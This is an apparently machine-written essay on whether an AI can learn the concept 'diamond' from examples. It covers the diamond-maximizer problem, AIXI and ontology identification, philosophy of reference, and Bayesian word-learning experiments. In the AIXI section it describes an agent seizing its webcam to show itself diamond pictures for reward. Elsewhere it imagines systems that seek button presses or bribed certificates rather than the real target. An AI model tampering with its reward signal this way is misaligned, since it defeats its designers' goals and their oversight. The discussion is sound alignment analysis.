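# Whether an AI system can learn a human concept such as diamond from demonstrations, and what internal structure would make this reliable

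## The diamond problem and what it asks

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a description of a computer program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows, using any amount of computing power. The problem is still open, and it has become a standard test case for the more practical question of whether a system can learn the human concept of diamond from examples and will then act on it.

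Here, a concept is whatever lets a learner sort cases, including new ones, into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. The concept's extension is the set of all things it applies to. The extension of "diamond" includes the stone in a ring, the grit on a saw blade and the synthetic stones described in *Lab-grown diamonds* (*Works in Progress*, 2024). A learner that counted only mined stones as diamonds would have a different concept from ours, even if it had never encountered a synthetic stone and so had never made an observable mistake.

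### Why diamond

Most things people want are hard to write down. In Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair uses a wish-granting machine to try to save his mother from a burning building. He specifies that her distance from the centre of the building should grow, and the machine blows the building up. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each condition he adds still leaves something out, because the wish depends on everything else he values, including her health, her state of mind and the dog.

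Diamond seems to have none of the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky defined the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as a nucleus of six protons with any number of neutrons. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time (strictly, the relativistic interval) that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. If people still cannot say how to build an agent that maximizes this score, then alignment is difficult for reasons besides the complexity of human values, and researchers can use the simple case to study those reasons separately.

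An early version of the definition required three neighbours instead of four, which describes graphite, until a reader pointed out the mistake. The corrected version still covers some atoms that nobody would call diamond, such as the central carbon in a molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature. Yudkowsky said that any crisp definition would do, provided people would recognise whatever scores highest as diamond. Only one of neopentane's five carbon atoms counts, so making it would be a poor way to score, and the flaw probably does no harm.

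The full version still has some hard problems. The agent runs on a physical computer, so it has to keep its goal stable if it rewrites itself, and it has to understand that its hardware is part of the world and can break. It may also meet other agents that can predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky therefore described a reduced version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which runs on an idealised computer outside the world and meets no such agents. He thought it plausible that this left one main difficulty, which he called ontology identification. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, said at the time that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

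### What a definition in words leaves undone

An agent that plans has a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe and what its actions will cause. The terms a world model uses to describe things are its ontology. One model might use atoms, another solid objects with surfaces, and another long lists of numbers with no obvious interpretation. The definition of diamond is written in a human ontology, so it can guide an agent only if it corresponds to something in the agent's ontology.

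Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published the puzzle, gives two reasons why the attachment can fail. First, people may be wrong about what diamonds are ultimately made of, so their definition names parts that the best theory no longer contains. This would have happened to a definition written before anyone knew that atoms have nuclei. Second, even if physics is finished, people may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model.

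### The argument from AIXI

The article makes the point with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent. In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. At each step $t$ AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (a webcam frame, say) and a reward $r_t$. The rule by which it chooses its action, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes out step by step, comes down to this:

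$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \max_{\pi}\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t},\, a\Big]$$

Each $\nu$ is a computer program that might be producing the agent's percepts. Given the history so far, $h_{<t}$, and the next action, it assigns probabilities to the next percept. Its weight $w_\nu$ starts out proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the program's shortest description, and weight then shifts toward programs that have predicted well. AIXI therefore considers every computable explanation of its surroundings and favours the simple ones that fit. $\pi$ is a plan that chooses each later action based on what has happened by then. The bracket contains the rewards from now to the end of the agent's life at step $m$, with later ones discounted by the factor $\gamma$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is their average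 if $\nu$ is right and the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. AIXI takes the action that begins the plan with the highest average reward across all the programs, weighted by $w_\nu$.

To make AIXI maximize diamond, we could try replacing $r_k$ in the bracket with $D_k$, the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours at step $k$. The difficulty is computing $D_k$, because the rule uses only a program $\nu$'s probabilities for percepts. Programmers can interpret those because they know the format of the webcam's data, but they know nothing about the rest of the program.

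The best-scoring program presumably contains some model of the outside world. This could be an atom-by-atom simulation, in which case the amount of diamond is encoded somewhere in an unknown format. It could also be much stranger. Arbital describes a program that simulates a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves, and then gets that civilisation to predict the agent's webcam data. To extract the amount of diamond from this program, a formula would have to locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts, find whatever concept of diamond it has, and rely on it having worked out how much diamond there is around AIXI. There is no general rule for getting a count of carbon atoms out of an arbitrary program that predicts well.

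That leaves the percepts, so suppose the designers reward pictures of diamonds. The agent then does best by taking control of its webcam. It might build a second machine that seizes the camera and shows it pictures of diamonds for as long as possible, which would earn the reward even if no diamonds existed.

Making the agent more intelligent does not help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) measures intelligence as expected reward over all computable environments, with simple environments weighted more heavily, and no agent can beat AIXI by that measure. The agent in the webcam story already predicts as well as possible, and it pursues its actual goal without misunderstanding anything. Extra ability mainly gives it more ways to obtain the pictures.

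Dropping the reward signal doesn't help much either. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of goals, partly because alignment may require a goal that users can specify. But their utility functions still assign a value to each possible history of actions and percepts. To write a function that scores each history by how much diamond it indicates, someone would need to know how percepts relate to diamonds, which is again the missing knowledge.

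Arbital also sketches a possible solution, which is to restrict the programs so that every hypothesis is a causal model, with named variables and arrows from causes to effects. The pixels on the webcam would then have causes inside the model. These causes are latent variables, which the system does not observe directly but which explain what it does observe. Designers could point the goal at whatever causes the pictures of diamonds rather than at the pictures themselves. The hope is that the model that best predicts the world would already contain diamond as one of its categories, perhaps number 803,844, and that someone could write a program to find it.

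### Learning in place of defining

In comments on the article, Christiano objected to this way of setting up the problem. He argued that the difficulty comes from the toy example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and mark the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees will not work for real systems. The serious proposals he knew of had a system learn from its perceptions how words relate to the world. He granted that there is "some real problem" about getting agents to care about things in the real world, but found this a strange way to approach it.

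He seems right about hand-written definitions. Developers do not build today's systems by listing atoms or supplying a formula for diamond. But the webcam argument does not depend on who writes the definition, because a system that learns the concept also receives only percepts. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a teacher holding up a strawberry. The system receives a pattern of pixels, not the physical fruit, so the training process has to connect the two.

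A demonstration is any example a teacher shows a learner, such as a labelled stone, a video of a mine, or a person sorting real gems from glass. Developers can train a network on such material in several ways. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts hidden or future parts of its data, without human labels. For example, a language model learns to guess the next word-fragment of a text. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as the main pre-training method for frontier systems, with reinforcement learning still playing an important role. In imitation learning, the network learns to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. A single system may be trained in all of these ways, and each can have a different effect on what "diamond" comes to mean inside the system and what it does about diamonds.

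### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether an AI can "learn diamond" often go wrong because people are answering different questions. There are at least three:

1. Does the system represent diamond at all?
2. Do the examples pick out that representation, rather than another one that fits them just as well?
3. Does the system act on it?

A chess program can't have a goal about diamonds because its world model contains only boards and pieces. AIXI is a less clear case, since it may well represent diamonds in a form that no one can use.

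A system can also represent diamond well and still learn from its examples to seek something else. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a person who presses a button whenever a strawberry appears on a pedestal. The record of button presses is consistent with three targets: strawberries, objects that make this person believe they see a strawberry, and anything that gets the button pressed. A convincing plastic strawberry would distinguish the first target from the other two, but the examples can't do so if they include no plastic fruit. Even a system that understands that plastic is not fruit could then learn to seek button presses.

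An AI system could learn to recognize diamonds without wanting them, just as a gemmologist can grade stones without wanting to own one. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, because readers were citing the essay as a failed prediction that AI would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that his point concerned what it takes to get a superintelligence to want something, not what it can predict or understand. A system that acts on the concept also need not maximize it. Alex Turner's training story in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* explicitly does not aim at a maximizer.

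For ordinary purposes, current models have greatly weakened the 2015 worry that a good predictor might have no usable concept of diamond. A model trained on text and images will say that a lab-grown stone is diamond and that cubic zirconia is not, explain the four bonds of each carbon atom, and recognise a rough crystal in a photograph, although no programmer gave it the definition. This evidence is behavioural, so it does not show that a single internal variable represents diamond, or that the model would handle a very strange case as people would.

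The other two questions have not become easier, and choosing the right concept from examples may have become harder. The more a system knows about the world, the more concepts it has that fit the same examples. These include diamond, but also "what a jeweller would certify as diamond", "what this annotator tends to label as diamond" and "what earns a high score here". Arbital makes the same point about the strawberry example. Once the system understands the person pressing the button, a concept that includes her habits and mistakes will predict the labels better than the concept of a strawberry does.

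## What pointing at a diamond leaves open

When a teacher explains a word by pointing at something and naming it, philosophers of language call this ostensive definition. Nearly everyone agrees that it works on people, but philosophers have long disagreed about what else it requires, and a machine may lack some of those things.

### What the learner has to bring

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, imagined someone pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". The learner could take "two" as the name of this particular group of nuts. If the teacher instead meant to name the group, the learner could take the name for a number. Similarly, if the teacher holds up a diamond ring, the learner could take "diamond" as the name of that one stone, or as a word for its shape, its sparkle or jewellery in general.

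The teacher can narrow the possibilities by saying "this number" or "this material". But the learner has to understand "number" or "material", and the teacher can explain those only with more words or more pointing. Pointing more carefully doesn't help much either. Wittgenstein asks the reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour. The gesture is roughly the same each time. The teacher may concentrate on something different, but a learner could share all of the teacher's experiences, down to following the edge of a circle with his eyes, and still later use "circle" for the wrong things.

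His clearest example is chess. A learner who hears "This is the king" learns how to use the piece only if he already knows the rules, or is being told them and at least knows what a piece in a game is.

So an example teaches a word only to a learner who already sorts the world in some suitable way. Pointing can still work, and Wittgenstein calls the definition of "two" by pointing to two nuts "perfectly exact". We can't infer from this argument how a given learner sorts the world; for that, Wittgenstein would have us watch how the learner uses the word afterwards. He adds that the same pointing, combined with different training, would have produced a quite different understanding.

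### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) gave the learner much more to start with and still found that the evidence left a word's meaning open. He imagines a linguist working out an unknown language without a dictionary. The speakers assent to "gavagai" when, and only when, a rabbit is in view, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But the word might instead apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, to attached parts of a rabbit, to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or to the abstract property of being a rabbit. Whenever one of these is in front of the speaker, the others are too.

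More pointing can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. The linguist would have to ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Is this one gavagai or two?", using local words for "same" and "one" that he also has to translate. Quine argued that if the linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part", he can adjust his translation of "same" to compensate, and all the evidence will still fit.

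In practice linguists choose "rabbit". According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), they follow an unspoken maxim that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine thought the maxim useful but denied that it gave the choice an objective basis.

This matters less for diamonds than it may seem. Quine's candidate meanings all apply in the same situations, when a rabbit is visible, and Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, summarises Quine as claiming that the rival schemes leave the truth of ordinary sentences largely unchanged. A learner that represents the world in terms of diamond stages would still find diamonds in the right places. The choice of unit starts to matter when diamonds are counted, because English uses "diamond" both for a material and for individual stones. Splitting a stone in two increases the number of diamonds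 but not the amount of diamond, so a system that learned to increase the number of stones could do very well by breaking them.

### Emeralds that turn out blue

Nelson Goodman's argument, unlike Quine's, leads to concepts that disagree about plain matters of fact. Goodman (1953), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, defined a new colour word, "grue", by reference to some future time $t$. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* comes to this:

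$$\text{grue}(x) \iff \big(E_t(x) \wedge \text{green}(x)\big) \;\vee\; \big(\neg E_t(x) \wedge \text{blue}(x)\big)$$

Here $E_t(x)$ means that someone examined $x$ before $t$. Every emerald examined before $t$ is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two generalisations predict different colours for the first emerald examined after $t$, green in the first case and blue in the second.

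We can do the same to the concept of diamond. Suppose a stone counts as "diamond*" if it appeared in the training data and is diamond, or if it did not appear and is cubic zirconia. Every training example fits diamond*, but a learner that adopts it will misclassify every new diamond.

Grue can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman showed this by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", so for that person the definition of green mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of a definition will tell the good words from the bad ones.

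Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we choose the one whose word has been used more in past predictions. This describes our habits well, and a network trained on human writing presumably picks up some of them. But entrenchment can't settle whether an old word applies to a new kind of object. Until the first synthetic stones, "diamond" and "diamond from the ground" applied to the same known objects. "Diamond" was already well entrenched, but people still had to decide whether it covered the new stones.

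Others have looked for the difference outside language. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, discusses the reply that grue is an unnatural property and that only natural properties support induction. Peter Gärdenfors gives a psychological version of this idea. He represents concepts as regions in a conceptual space, where similar things lie close together. A natural concept has to be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green is a convex region of the space of colours. If we add time as a dimension, grue breaks into two pieces at $t$, so it is not convex.

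Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that this shows only which concepts are efficient for a certain kind of mind. They take up Gärdenfors's own worry that anyone free to choose the space could make any concept they liked count as natural, even "cat or electron". The objection seems right, and it matters in practice for machines. Training determines which stones a network represents as similar, so a concept that is convex in its space need not be convex in ours.

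Goodman proved that the examples and the rules of logic don't select a concept by themselves, but not that all the candidates are equally probable. A learner that starts with some preference among them, as Bayesian learners do, can rule out grue quickly.

### Letting the sample decide

So far we have assumed that the learner must have the right concept in its head. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that for many words, people don't need this. On the older view, a word applies to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers "ignorance and error" Kripke's most powerful argument against that view. The argument is that people can talk about things they know very little about or are badly mistaken about, so a description in their heads can't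 be what connects the word to the thing.

Putnam made the point with a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts on hearing "water". Yet Putnam holds that the first man's word already applied to H₂O and the second's to XYZ. What fixes the extension, on his account, is the stuff that people point to. If $s$ is the liquid in the teacher's glass in the actual world, then for every possible world $W$ and everything $x$ in it:

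$$x \text{ is water} \iff x \text{ is the same liquid as } s$$

"Same liquid" means sharing the important physical properties, which chemists may take a long time to discover. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the teacher will want to withdraw the definition, because she was assuming that the glass held the same liquid as most of what people call water.

The theory explains how people correct themselves. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes would have taken for gold but that we could distinguish from gold with modern tests. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, even as Archimedes himself used the word, and would have agreed after seeing the metal behave differently in experiments. Similarly, Kripke gives "Gold has atomic number 79" as an example of a truth that people had to discover but that could not have been otherwise.

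Experts also have a role in Putnam's account. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees are the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because some people in his community can tell them apart. Someone who buys a gold ring relies on others in the same way.

This sounds very promising for developers, who could show the system some stones and have it seek whatever shares their nature, without having to define diamond. The system would also correct for bad labels. If the samples included a few pieces of cubic zirconia, it would discard them as soon as it detected that they were made of something else.

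Putnam's teacher intends the word to apply to whatever shares the sample's hidden nature, but a set of labelled photographs doesn't contain that intention. A network that only learns to reproduce the labels will learn to count the zirconia as diamond. If a developer on Twin Earth trained the same network on lookalike stones with no carbon in them, the two networks could end up identical, and each would accept the other's stones. Putnam's theory implies which of those verdicts would be mistakes, but it provides no mechanism for avoiding them.

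Deference to experts also needs care, because a system might wrongly learn the concept "what a jeweller would certify as diamond". The buyer of a gold ring treats the assayer's word as evidence that the ring is gold. If someone bribed the assayer to certify a brass ring, it is still brass. A system that took the certificate as the definition of diamond would have no reason to reject one obtained by bribery.

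### The same stone under several names

Even a learner that looks for hidden natures has to find the right one. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". In their example, which Scholz and Vosgerau quote, someone who points to an echidna also points to a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so something has to make the new word apply to the animal as one of these kinds and not another. Likewise, a stone can be a diamond, a gem, a crystal and a piece of carbon, and each of these kinds has a different standard for which other things count as the same.

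The problem would disappear if every object belonged to only one natural kind, but Scholz and Vosgerau report the philosopher Judith Crane's point that this is very hard to maintain, because it would disqualify most of the kinds that scientists use. Putnam's remedy was for the teacher to add a marker, as in "this liquid" or "this animal", or to leave it to the context. But the learner has to understand the marker already, as with Wittgenstein's "number". Markers are also rather coarse, since "this mineral" rules out "gem" but leaves both "diamond" and "crystal" as possible meanings.

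Putnam's earlier essay *Is semantics possible* (1970) described natural kinds as classes of things that *we* regard as having explanatory importance. Which classes qualify therefore depends on who "we" are, since a heat engineer, a jeweller and a chemist want different things explained.

Contrasting examples remove much of the ambiguity. A ruby labeled "not diamond" excludes "gem", a piece of quartz excludes "crystal", and the graphite in a pencil excludes "carbon". The remaining concepts classify all the familiar stones the same way and differ only on unusual ones.

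### Where diamond stops

Chemical composition is enough to rule out some lookalikes. Cubic zirconia is made of zirconium and oxygen, usually with a little of another oxide to stabilise it. Nobody who takes diamond to be a particular material will count cubic zirconia as diamond, even if it sparkles like one.

Carbon-13 diamond is nearly as easy to classify. About one natural carbon atom in a hundred has seven neutrons instead of six, and laboratories can grow diamond from these heavier atoms alone. The crystal is about 8 per cent denser than usual but has the same lattice and bonds. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes this crystal, and chemists also call it diamond. Still, the isotopes affect how well a diamond conducts heat, so an engineer who cools electronics with diamond might have defined it differently.

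Lonsdaleite is a harder case. Each atom inside it has four carbon neighbours, as in diamond, but the layers repeat in a different order, which makes the crystal hexagonal instead of cubic. Some mineralogists have argued that the natural samples are ordinary diamond with many faults in its layers. Better measurements can settle that dispute, but not whether a perfect hexagonal crystal would count as diamond. Its other name, "hexagonal diamond", suggests that it would, but a definition that requires a cubic crystal excludes it. Under Yudkowsky's score, a large lump of lonsdaleite would count as much as a diamond with the same number of atoms, if it lasted as long.

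Tetrahedral amorphous carbon, used in hard coatings, is a more extreme case. Most of its atoms have four carbon neighbours and so count toward the score, but they form no repeating lattice. Coatings of this family are sold as "diamond-like carbon", so presumably even the sellers don't consider them diamond.

It is also unclear how small a diamond can be. Adamantane is a molecule whose ten carbon atoms form the smallest cage in the diamond lattice. None of them has four carbon neighbours, so its score is zero. Chemistry sets no exact number of atoms, between this molecule and a visible stone, at which a structure becomes a diamond.

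There is hardly any dispute that laboratory-grown stones have diamond's lattice and bonds, although specialists can usually detect how a stone grew. The United States Federal Trade Commission, which publishes guides on how jewellers may describe their goods, used to define a diamond as a natural mineral. In 2018 it dropped the word "natural" because laboratory stones have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones, which is close to Putnam's reasoning. The commission still expects sellers to say that a stone came from a laboratory, because many buyers care about its origin. The guides also keep a rule that serves jewellery buyers and has no basis in physics, which is that a seller who says just "diamond" should mean a stone with at least seventeen polished facets.

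Scientists can measure exactly how each of these materials differs from an ordinary diamond. Whether a material still counts as a diamond depends on what people want to use the word for, and in several cases they disagree or have never had to decide.

### What people go by

If Kripke and Putnam are right about the meanings of words, we should see some sign of it in how ordinary people sort things. The psychologist Frank Keil looked for one in experiments with children, which he described in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). In one story, doctors shave a raccoon, dye it black with a white stripe and sew a sac of smelly liquid into its body. Most of the five-year-olds said the animal was now a skunk, but most of the nine- and ten-year-olds said it was still a raccoon. In another story, doctors turn a coffee pot into a bird feeder, and children of all ages agreed that it was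 now a bird feeder.

The older children evidently looked past appearances for animals but not for tools. This gives Putnam some support, though the children had no theory of what makes a raccoon a raccoon, and a story about surgeons may itself suggest that only the surface has changed. The result also doesn't apply neatly to stones. A raccoon seems to stay a raccoon because of its birth and its insides, but where a diamond's atoms came from hardly matters to a chemist. Companies make diamonds from the carbon in cremated remains, and a customer may treasure such a stone for its origin without believing that it is still ash. The instruction "look for the hidden nature" is therefore incomplete, because people look for different things in different kinds of object.

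Barbara Malt's *Water Is Not H2O* (1994) is harder to reconcile with the theory. She asked people how much H₂O they thought various liquids contained, and compared their answers with what people call water. The estimates for liquids called water overlapped with those for other liquids, whereas they should have been higher if the name depended only on H₂O content. People believed, for example, that tea contains more H₂O than swamp water. A liquid's source, location and use all helped explain whether people called it water.

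A defender of Putnam can answer that we say "tea" because it is the more useful word, and that anyone would admit a cup of tea is mostly water. This is a fair reply about the meaning of "water", but it doesn't help a system that learns from labels, because the system receives people's choice of words, which depends on both usefulness and chemistry. A photograph of an engagement ring will probably have the caption "diamond", and a photograph of a saw blade with diamond grit on its edge will probably have the caption "saw".

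### The human concept as a target

"The human concept of diamond" could therefore refer to several things, and philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes the main positions. If concepts are mental representations, a machine that shares ours needs the same type of internal state. If they are abilities, it needs to tell diamonds from other things and draw the right conclusions about them, by whatever means. If they are abstract meanings, different minds can grasp the same concept through different representations.

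The ability seems the most sensible target for someone who wants a machine to make diamonds, as long as it includes accepting correction. A system with this ability would agree with informed people about ordinary diamonds. It would stop calling a stone a diamond when tests showed that the stone had the wrong structure, even if every label was "diamond". It would consult experts without making their approval its goal.

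People may not have decided whether lonsdaleite, a form of carbon with hexagonal crystals, counts as diamond. If they haven't, more examples can't teach the system the answer. Someone has to decide, and the sensible choice depends on what the material is for. A manufacturer of grinding tools may be glad to include lonsdaleite. Purpose also matters for laboratory-grown diamonds, so a jeweller filling an order for an engagement ring should first ask whether the couple would mind one.

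## How examples narrow the choice

A learner needs some initial preferences among concepts to rule out oddities like Goodman's "grue". Bayesian models of learning describe how such preferences combine with evidence. With suitable preferences, a learner may need only a few examples. But it can reason correctly and still end up with a concept that is too narrow.

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a learner that weighs hypotheses about which objects a word covers. Each hypothesis $h$ is a set of objects. It has a prior probability $p(h)$, which is how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. After a set of examples $X$, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis a new probability, called its posterior:

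$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

The term $p(X \mid h)$, the likelihood, is the probability of getting these examples if $h$ is right. Suppose the teacher picks each example at random from the things the word covers. If $h$ covers $|h|$ objects, each has a chance of $1/|h|$ of coming up, so for $n$ examples:

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

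If $h$ leaves out any of the examples, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this formula the size principle. When the examples fit both a small set and a large one, they are better evidence for the small set, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose a learner has four candidate meanings for "diamond", each contained in the one above it in the table. A teacher shows it diamonds in a jeweller's shop, one after another.

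| What "diamond" covers | Objects | Prior | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny things | 2,000 | 59.9% | 14% | 1% | <1% | <1% |
| Clear gems | 400 | 30% | 36% | 13% | 2% | <1% |
| Diamonds | 100 | 10% | 48% | 69% | 44% | 14% |
| Diamonds in jewellers' shops | 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 17% | 54% | 86% |

The figures for three examples come from multiplying each prior by its likelihood. For diamonds this gives $0.1 \times (1/100)^3 = 1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, and for shop diamonds $0.001 \times (1/20)^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. The other two products are far smaller.

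The first two examples help a lot, because they nearly eliminate "shiny things". After that the learner gets worse, although its reasoning is valid, because it wrongly assumes that the teacher picks examples at random. She did all her filming in a shop. Random picks from all diamonds would produce three shop diamonds in a row less than one time in a hundred, so the learner treats her examples as evidence that the concept is narrower than "diamond".

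With only three examples, the result depends heavily on the prior. If the learner had given "shop diamonds" a prior of 0.0001, the correct hypothesis would still have a probability of about 85 per cent after three examples. But two more shop diamonds would put the narrow hypothesis ahead by about three to one, so a lower prior only delays the problem. Varied examples work much better. If the fourth example is a diamond in a museum, the probability of "shop diamonds" drops to zero and that of "diamonds" rises to about 99 per cent.

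The table leaves out narrower hypotheses, such as "these three stones and no others". The likelihood of this one is 1/27, compared with one in a million for "diamonds". To keep "diamonds" ahead, the learner has to give the narrower hypothesis a prior at least 37,000 times smaller than the prior for "diamonds". Xu and Tenenbaum point out more generally that a learner with equal priors for all possible sets would always settle on exactly the objects it had seen. It can generalise only if it starts by giving almost no weight to the vast majority of sets.

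A neural network may not follow the size principle. An ordinary image classifier learns to predict the label from the picture. Given a picture of a shop diamond, all four hypotheses in the table predict the label "diamond" with certainty, so the label is no evidence for the narrow one. A model that learns to generate pictures for the word "diamond" is closer to Xu and Tenenbaum's learner, because training scores it on how much probability it gives to the pictures in the data. If those pictures all come from shops, it will learn to produce shop diamonds.

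### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this. They asked 22 students to help a puppet that spoke another language get the objects it wanted. The students saw either one or three examples of an invented word, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs. The trials covered animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the results below are averages over all three.

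After a single example, the students chose 96 per cent of the closest matches, such as other Dalmatians, 76 per cent of the objects one level up, such as other breeds of dog, and 9 per cent of the more distant objects, such as other animals. After three Dalmatians, the figure for other breeds fell to 16 per cent. The two extra Dalmatians are consistent with "dog", so a learner that rules out hypotheses only when an example contradicts them would have had no reason to narrow its choice. When the three examples were different breeds, the students chose 91 per cent of the objects at the level of other breeds.

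Young children did much the same with toys. In one experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, the experimenter either named one terrier three times or named three terriers once each, so all the children heard the word equally often. The children applied the word to 40 per cent of the other dogs after seeing one terrier named, and to 6 per cent after seeing three. Seeing more terriers evidently narrowed the word's meaning more than hearing the same terrier named again.

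The computer model that Xu and Tenenbaum fitted to these results got its candidate meanings from people. After the word task, the students rated how similar pairs of objects were, using the aspects that had mattered to them when choosing. A program then grouped similar objects into clusters, and those into larger clusters, and each cluster became a hypothesis. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, give the rule for the priors:

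$$p(h) \propto \text{height}(\text{parent of } h) - \text{height}(h)$$

The height of a cluster is the average dissimilarity of the objects in it, and its parent is the next larger cluster. A group of similar objects that differ greatly from their nearest neighbours therefore gets a high prior. This rule seems sensible, but it relies on human judgments of similarity. The model explains how people choose among human concepts, and a machine would have to acquire similar candidates in some other way.

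### The dispute over the experiments

People who see three Dalmatians side by side can compare them in detail and notice exactly what they share. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that this comparison might be enough to make people choose narrowly, and that probability had little to do with it. Outside the laboratory, people mostly meet examples of a word at different times and places.

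They first repeated the original experiment and found the same effect. Participants chose 48 per cent of the objects one level up after a single example and 11 per cent after three. When the three examples were shown one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, with 31 per cent after a single example and 53 per cent after three. Next they used six examples in a row. The size principle predicts even narrower choices after six examples, but participants chose 52 per cent after six and 40 per cent after one, a difference that was not significant.

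Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, found another explanation. In the two experiments where the effect failed, participants had always seen the groups of examples before the single ones. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying the timing, the order and two smaller details of the procedure. They reproduced the original effect and its reversal, but only the order reliably predicted which one they got. Three examples narrowed people's choices strongly when the single examples came first, even if the three appeared one at a time, but the effect disappeared or slightly reversed when the groups came first.

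Lewis and Frank propose that someone who has already seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth example, and so chooses narrowly there too. Results from Spencer and colleagues' own supplementary experiments fit this. When participants saw three examples together before the single ones, they chose only 25 and 16 per cent of the objects one level up after a single example, compared with 48 per cent in the main replication. But the proposal does not easily explain why it made no difference whether the fourth Dalmatian had the same invented name as the first three, since people usually assume that a new word has a new meaning. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the names, which is plausible because nobody tested them on the names.

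Jenkins and colleagues later built a model of Spencer's account, in which patches of simulated neural activity stand for the objects. The patches for objects that appear together inhibit one another, which sharpens the activity and narrows the choice. This model fitted Spencer's data better than the Bayesian one, even after a penalty for its 19 adjustable parameters (the Bayesian model had two). In the experiment with six examples, the Bayesian model did worse than a rule that guesses 50 per cent for everything. But the comparison used only Spencer's data, and the groups of examples came first in both sequential experiments, so it can't show whether timing or order caused the reversal.

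On balance, Lewis and Frank have the better case, because they tested far more people and varied timing and order separately. If they are right, people do become suspicious when all the examples are of one narrow kind. Small details of a lesson can also change what people count as an example, which the formula takes as given.

### Choosing a set of examples that leaves one candidate

A teacher needn't rely on luck in picking her examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher can get away with. They start from a concept class $C$, which is the collection of all concepts the learner might consider. A teaching sequence for a concept $c$ is a list of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other concept in $C$. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for its hardest concept:

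$$\text{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the set of all teaching sequences for $c$, and $|T|$ is the number of examples in $T$.

The definition has to prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance, such as showing stone 17 to mean "the concept is diamond", whatever stone 17 is. Goldman and Kearns therefore require the examples to teach the concept to every learner that considers only concepts consistent with the labels. Under that rule, only an example that contradicts a wrong concept can rule it out.

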